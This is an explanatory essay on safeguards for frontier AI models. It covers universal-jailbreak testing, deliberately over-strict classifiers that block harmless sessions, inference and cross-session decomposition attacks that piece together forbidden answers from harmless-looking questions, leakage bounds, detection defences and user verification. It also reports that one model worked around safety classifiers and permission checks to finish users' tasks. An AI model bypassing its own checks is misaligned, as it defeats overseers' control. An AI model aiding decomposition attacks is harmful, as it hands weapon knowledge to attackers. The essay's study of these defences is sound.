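Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly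 enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

As with role-based refusals, these tests can find leaks but can't rule them out. Shortly before launching Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer, itself included, that yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for models with these abilities. It launched the model with classifiers that it had deliberately made too strict. They intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including some harmless ones.

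In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the security blogger Sebastian van de Meer describes how a classifier stopped Opus 5.5 during one of his programming sessions and Opus 4.8 took over. He applied for verification the same day and got access after an identity check. He points out that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write can trigger them.

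In Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that this was because the safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to security. It also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests was on the fallback model. Handing a request to a weaker fallback model limits what an attacker can gain, but that model may be easier to attack.

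The model can also bypass its own safeguards. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and some related behaviour made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses.

### Inferring a forbidden answer

Even a classifier that never misjudged a request could let a forbidden answer through in pieces. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to write something forbidden, and fails if a filter blocks it. An "inferential adversary" wants forbidden information, and succeeds if it can be worked out from answers the filter allows. This is the same as the distinction between access control and inference control.

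They measure the second attacker's success by what he believes. Let *p* be the probability he gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before he uses the model, and *p*′ the probability he gives it afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*).

Suppose the question has four possible answers, and the attacker starts with a pure guess (25 per cent) and ends up 90 per cent sure of the right one. The leakage is then 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The *p*′ at the front gives less weight to gains that leave the attacker with little confidence in the right answer. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent are both ninefold, but the first counts as 1.98 and the second as 0.02.

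Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had marked as unsafe. In their attack, a small model asked a larger one several harmless-looking questions and drew its own conclusion from the answers. They compared it with a standard jailbreak, which tries to get the forbidden answer directly:

| Attacking model | Biology: inference | Biology: jailbreak | Chemistry: inference | Chemistry: jailbreak |
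|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Inference leaked more in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could be due to chance. It was also harder to notice. With Llama as the attacker, the filter raised about three flags per 100 attacks on biology questions, and each attack typically took six exchanges. Making a weapon requires much more than picking the right answer out of four, so the experiment measures gains in knowledge rather than danger.

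### A limit on leakage

The provider can't know what an attacker already believes, so Glukhov and colleagues define their guarantee for a chosen set of possible starting beliefs, much as query auditors do. A system meets the (*k*, ε) limit if, for all starting beliefs in that set and every choice of *k* questions, the leakage averaged over the model's possible answers is at most ε. Only confidence in forbidden answers counts as leakage, so becoming certain of a harmless wrong answer does not.

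Nobody could check every possible set of *k* questions, but the provider can limit each answer separately. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most

*k*ε + *d*,

where *d* accounts for the ways in which the answers depend on one another. It is zero if, given the fact that the attacker is after, the model's answers are fixed or independent.

The first term works like the privacy budget in differential privacy, but the leakage limit holds only for the assumed beliefs, and only on average. Unlike in differential privacy, the limit applies to a conclusion rather than a record, which suits an ability that the model learned from thousands of documents.

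Glukhov and colleagues also describe a system that would meet the limit, based on a method for asking sensitive questions in surveys. With probability *t*, this "randomised response" mechanism passes on the model's answer, and otherwise it returns a blank. Let *W* be the average leakage from the most revealing question that any attacker in the set could ask. The provider then sets

*t* = ε / *W*,

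or *t* = 1 if ε is larger than *W*. If *W* is 1.15 and ε is 0.05, the user gets an answer 4.3 per cent of the time. A blank reveals nothing, because its probability does not depend on the answer. In that respect the mechanism resembles a simulatable auditor.

However, a serious leak is possible even when the average leak is small. An attacker who asks the most revealing question 20 times has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one full answer. This is within the guarantee, which allows 20 answers to leak a total of 20 × 0.05 = 1. To keep the total at 0.05 over 100 questions, the provider would have to set ε at 0.0005 for each, and the system would answer about one question in 2,300.

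### The proved trade-off with usefulness

Blanks are just as useless to honest users. If the system answers 4.3 per cent of the time, it is 4.3 per cent as useful on the questions it covers. A better mechanism might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit for every mechanism that keeps the leakage from one answer to ε. The information that an honest user can expect to gain from an answer is at most ε plus

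- whatever she wants to know that the answer to the forbidden question would not tell her, and
- whatever the model's answer tells an attacker about permitted conclusions.

The limit uses the forbidden question and the attacker that make this sum smallest.

When someone wants help with a holiday, the request is unrelated to cyberattacks, so the first quantity is large and the limit hardly matters. A defender who needs to know whether an intruder could exploit a certain flaw wants the same fact as the intruder, so the first quantity is close to zero. If nearly everything the answer conveys is about the forbidden fact, the second quantity is small too, and the defender can learn little more than ε, however well the provider designs its filter.

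This is a strong argument for verifying users, because the trade-off applies to systems that have to treat defenders and intruders alike. A provider that knows which of them is asking can set a high limit for the defender and a low one for the intruder. It then relies on the identity check to tell them apart, which no filter could do.

Companies have not adopted this limit, and it would be hard to apply. A provider would need to list the forbidden questions, choose the attackers' starting beliefs and calculate *W* over every question that somebody might ask. Anthropic's classifiers don't calculate *W*, so they don't provide a value for ε.

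### Questions spread across conversations

An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can ask each question in a new conversation, like the user who asks for one salary total on Monday and another on Tuesday. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested how useful the answers would be. They took 600 harmful aims and had a model without safety training turn each into five neutral-looking questions. Eight other models answered the questions, each in isolation, and the first model combined the answers. These are the refusal rates of four of the models, and of all eight together:

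| Model | Refused | Partly refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| All eight | 3.2% | 7.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.2 often identified a risk and withheld some information, but what it disclosed was still useful once combined. DeepSeek's complete refusals gave the attacker less information. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to help the attacker more. Liao and colleagues used four language models to judge which of two combined answers would be more useful. Some of the judges often disagreed, so the comparison is weak evidence of actual danger.

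They also offer a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more useful to such an attacker. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers reach the forbidden goal, and *R*\* the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Let Δ measure how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones. Then for *k* questions of the same kind,

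|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* has to move closer to *R*\*. If the training data contains the pieces of a dangerous plan, a better model will tend to supply them. The theorem does not imply that the risk always grows. It can also be too loose to help, because with five questions the right-hand side reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and a long answer could easily differ from the ideal by more than that.

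### A defence that searches earlier questions

Liao and colleagues' defence keeps a bank of past questions. When a new one arrives, a small model searches the bank for others that might serve the same purpose, and a second model judges the new question together with those. Ordinary search programs look for similar wording, which is not enough. Questions about ticket security features, printing at home and resale websites are worded differently, but together they suggest that someone wants to sell fake concert tickets. The researchers therefore trained the small model on groups of questions that shared a purpose.

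They tested the defence on reworded questions. The last column gives the result when the second model received five questions that really did belong with the new one, so the search could not go wrong:

| Model that judges | Harmful cases caught with 1 earlier question | With 3 | With 5 | With 5 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 64% | 72% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 66% | 74% | 77% |
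| Qwen3 14B | 39% | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 66% | 77% | 78% |

Every model did better with more history, but the best one missed more than a fifth of the harmful cases even when given the right questions. The larger Qwen model raised fewer false alarms than the smaller ones but missed more harmful cases.

With five earlier questions, about 91 per cent of Llama's alarms were correct. That share would be far lower in ordinary use, where few people have harmful aims. For illustration, if half the test questions were harmful, Llama would have raised false alarms on about 7 per cent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates but only one harmful question in 1,000, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false.

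Search also becomes less accurate when questions look similar but have different purposes, especially when the purpose is harmful. The researchers mixed their test questions with 50,000 real ones from a chatbot's users. For 96 per cent of the test questions, the top result was another question with the same purpose. This fell to 77 per cent when they added questions that looked similar but had different purposes. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models they compared scored 51 to 62 per cent for harmful aims and 88 to 96 per cent for harmless ones.

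Like a query auditor, the defence needs a history of users' questions and has difficulty with users who divide the questions among several accounts. An attacker can also use several companies' models. Liao and colleagues call their method a monitoring tool, not a complete defence, and warn that storing and searching everyone's questions raises privacy problems.

Anthropic already keeps some of this history. Since June 2026 it has stored all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that involve many requests. Its verification programme also requires storage, though some organisations are exempt. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they apply only to people who want more access. Someone who uses Fable and tries to piece together what Mythos would tell him does not have to join the programme.

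### Tiers or separate models

Anthropic's best evidence for giving defenders access is the number of vulnerabilities they have found with it. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them have so far been rated critical or high severity, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because only some partners answered its survey. These figures show that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities is valuable to defenders, but they don't measure how well the safeguards keep it from everyone else.

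Verification also does not stop an approved user from misusing the ability or losing control of an account. To limit these risks, Anthropic requires companies in the two higher tiers to attest that they check their employees' backgrounds and use phishing-resistant logins, among other things. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and may give them only finished results that its staff have reviewed. But much of this relies on what applicants say about themselves, and a real penetration tester can still pass an exploit to a friend.

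The programmes also give AI companies a say in which defenders can compete, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Restrictions also achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. But he was criticising the government's action against Fable, and his finding may not apply to Mythos with its safeguards relaxed.

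A public model that lacked the restricted ability would be safer, because a classifier's mistake could not give users access to it. The developer would still have to check who may use the model that has it, but an attacker who got past the public model's safeguards would gain much less. However, training a second leading model is expensive, and nobody has shown that removable modules work in models of that size.

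Withholding dangerous instructions from training might not be enough either. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained small models on text containing the separate facts behind 100 how-to instructions but not the instructions themselves. The larger the model, the higher the probability it gave to the missing instructions.

A developer could avoid the cost of a second model by giving unverified users an older one for everything, but those users would then lose the better model even for writing letters or planning holidays. Anthropic uses the older model only for flagged requests, so most people lose very little, but it accepts that some dangerous requests will reach the full model.

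That risk is easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. If someone gets one exploit past the classifiers, defenders may still be able to repair the flaw, and Anthropic can close the account. A single success with a pathogen could do irreversible harm. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so protecting the public from that ability depends on the model's refusals and on classifiers that nobody can prove will work.
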